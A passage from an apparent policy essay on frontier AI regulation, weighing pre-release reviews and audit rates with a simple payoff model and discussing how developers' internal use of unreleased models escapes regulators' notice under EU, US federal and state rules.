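Requiring both reviews, as *Certified Safe* proposes, isn't worthwhile with these numbers. After the more accurate early review, only 3 of the 66 remaining runs (4.5 percent) are dangerous, and a second review is worthwhile only if more than 7.5 percent are. A larger harm could justify both. The proposal allows a government to start with approval before release and add the training permit later, when models become more attractive to thieves. This seems sensible, because *g* would rise with the threat of theft and the agency would have had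 time to learn how accurate forecasts are.

### Models the regulator doesn't know about

Companies can use a model for valuable work without releasing it. They may remove safeguards that a customer version would have and let the model write code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper argue that this leaves regulators with a circular problem, because they need information to establish that the law covers a system but often can't demand that information until they know it does.

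The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is more than any state law provides. But the department would have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years without the department finding out, unless an employee reported it.

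The laws in force only partly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably applies to most models that companies use internally, but the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word.

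Timing is a problem even when the state knows about a model. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and gives it new tools every day until March. Each change may look too small to report, but together they make the model much more capable. The next quarterly summary would describe a different system from the one the company assessed.

A gate that applies only to release can also make the regulator's records misleading. Suppose that internal use of a dangerous model is worth 60 to its developer. In the audit example, a developer that admitted the danger got nothing, but now it gets 60. If it lies, it can expect

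100(1 − *a*) + (60 − 400)*a* = 100 − 440*a*.

An audit rate of just over 9 percent is now enough to deter lying, down from 20 percent. The regulator would receive honest reports and approve no dangerous releases, but developers could still be running all 30 dangerous models in every 100 internally.

A regulator could learn about more of these models if developers had to register every large training run, whether or not they planned a release. It would need another source to find unregistered runs. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and research on tracking the use of computing power. After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Congress may also address internal use directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require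 disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.
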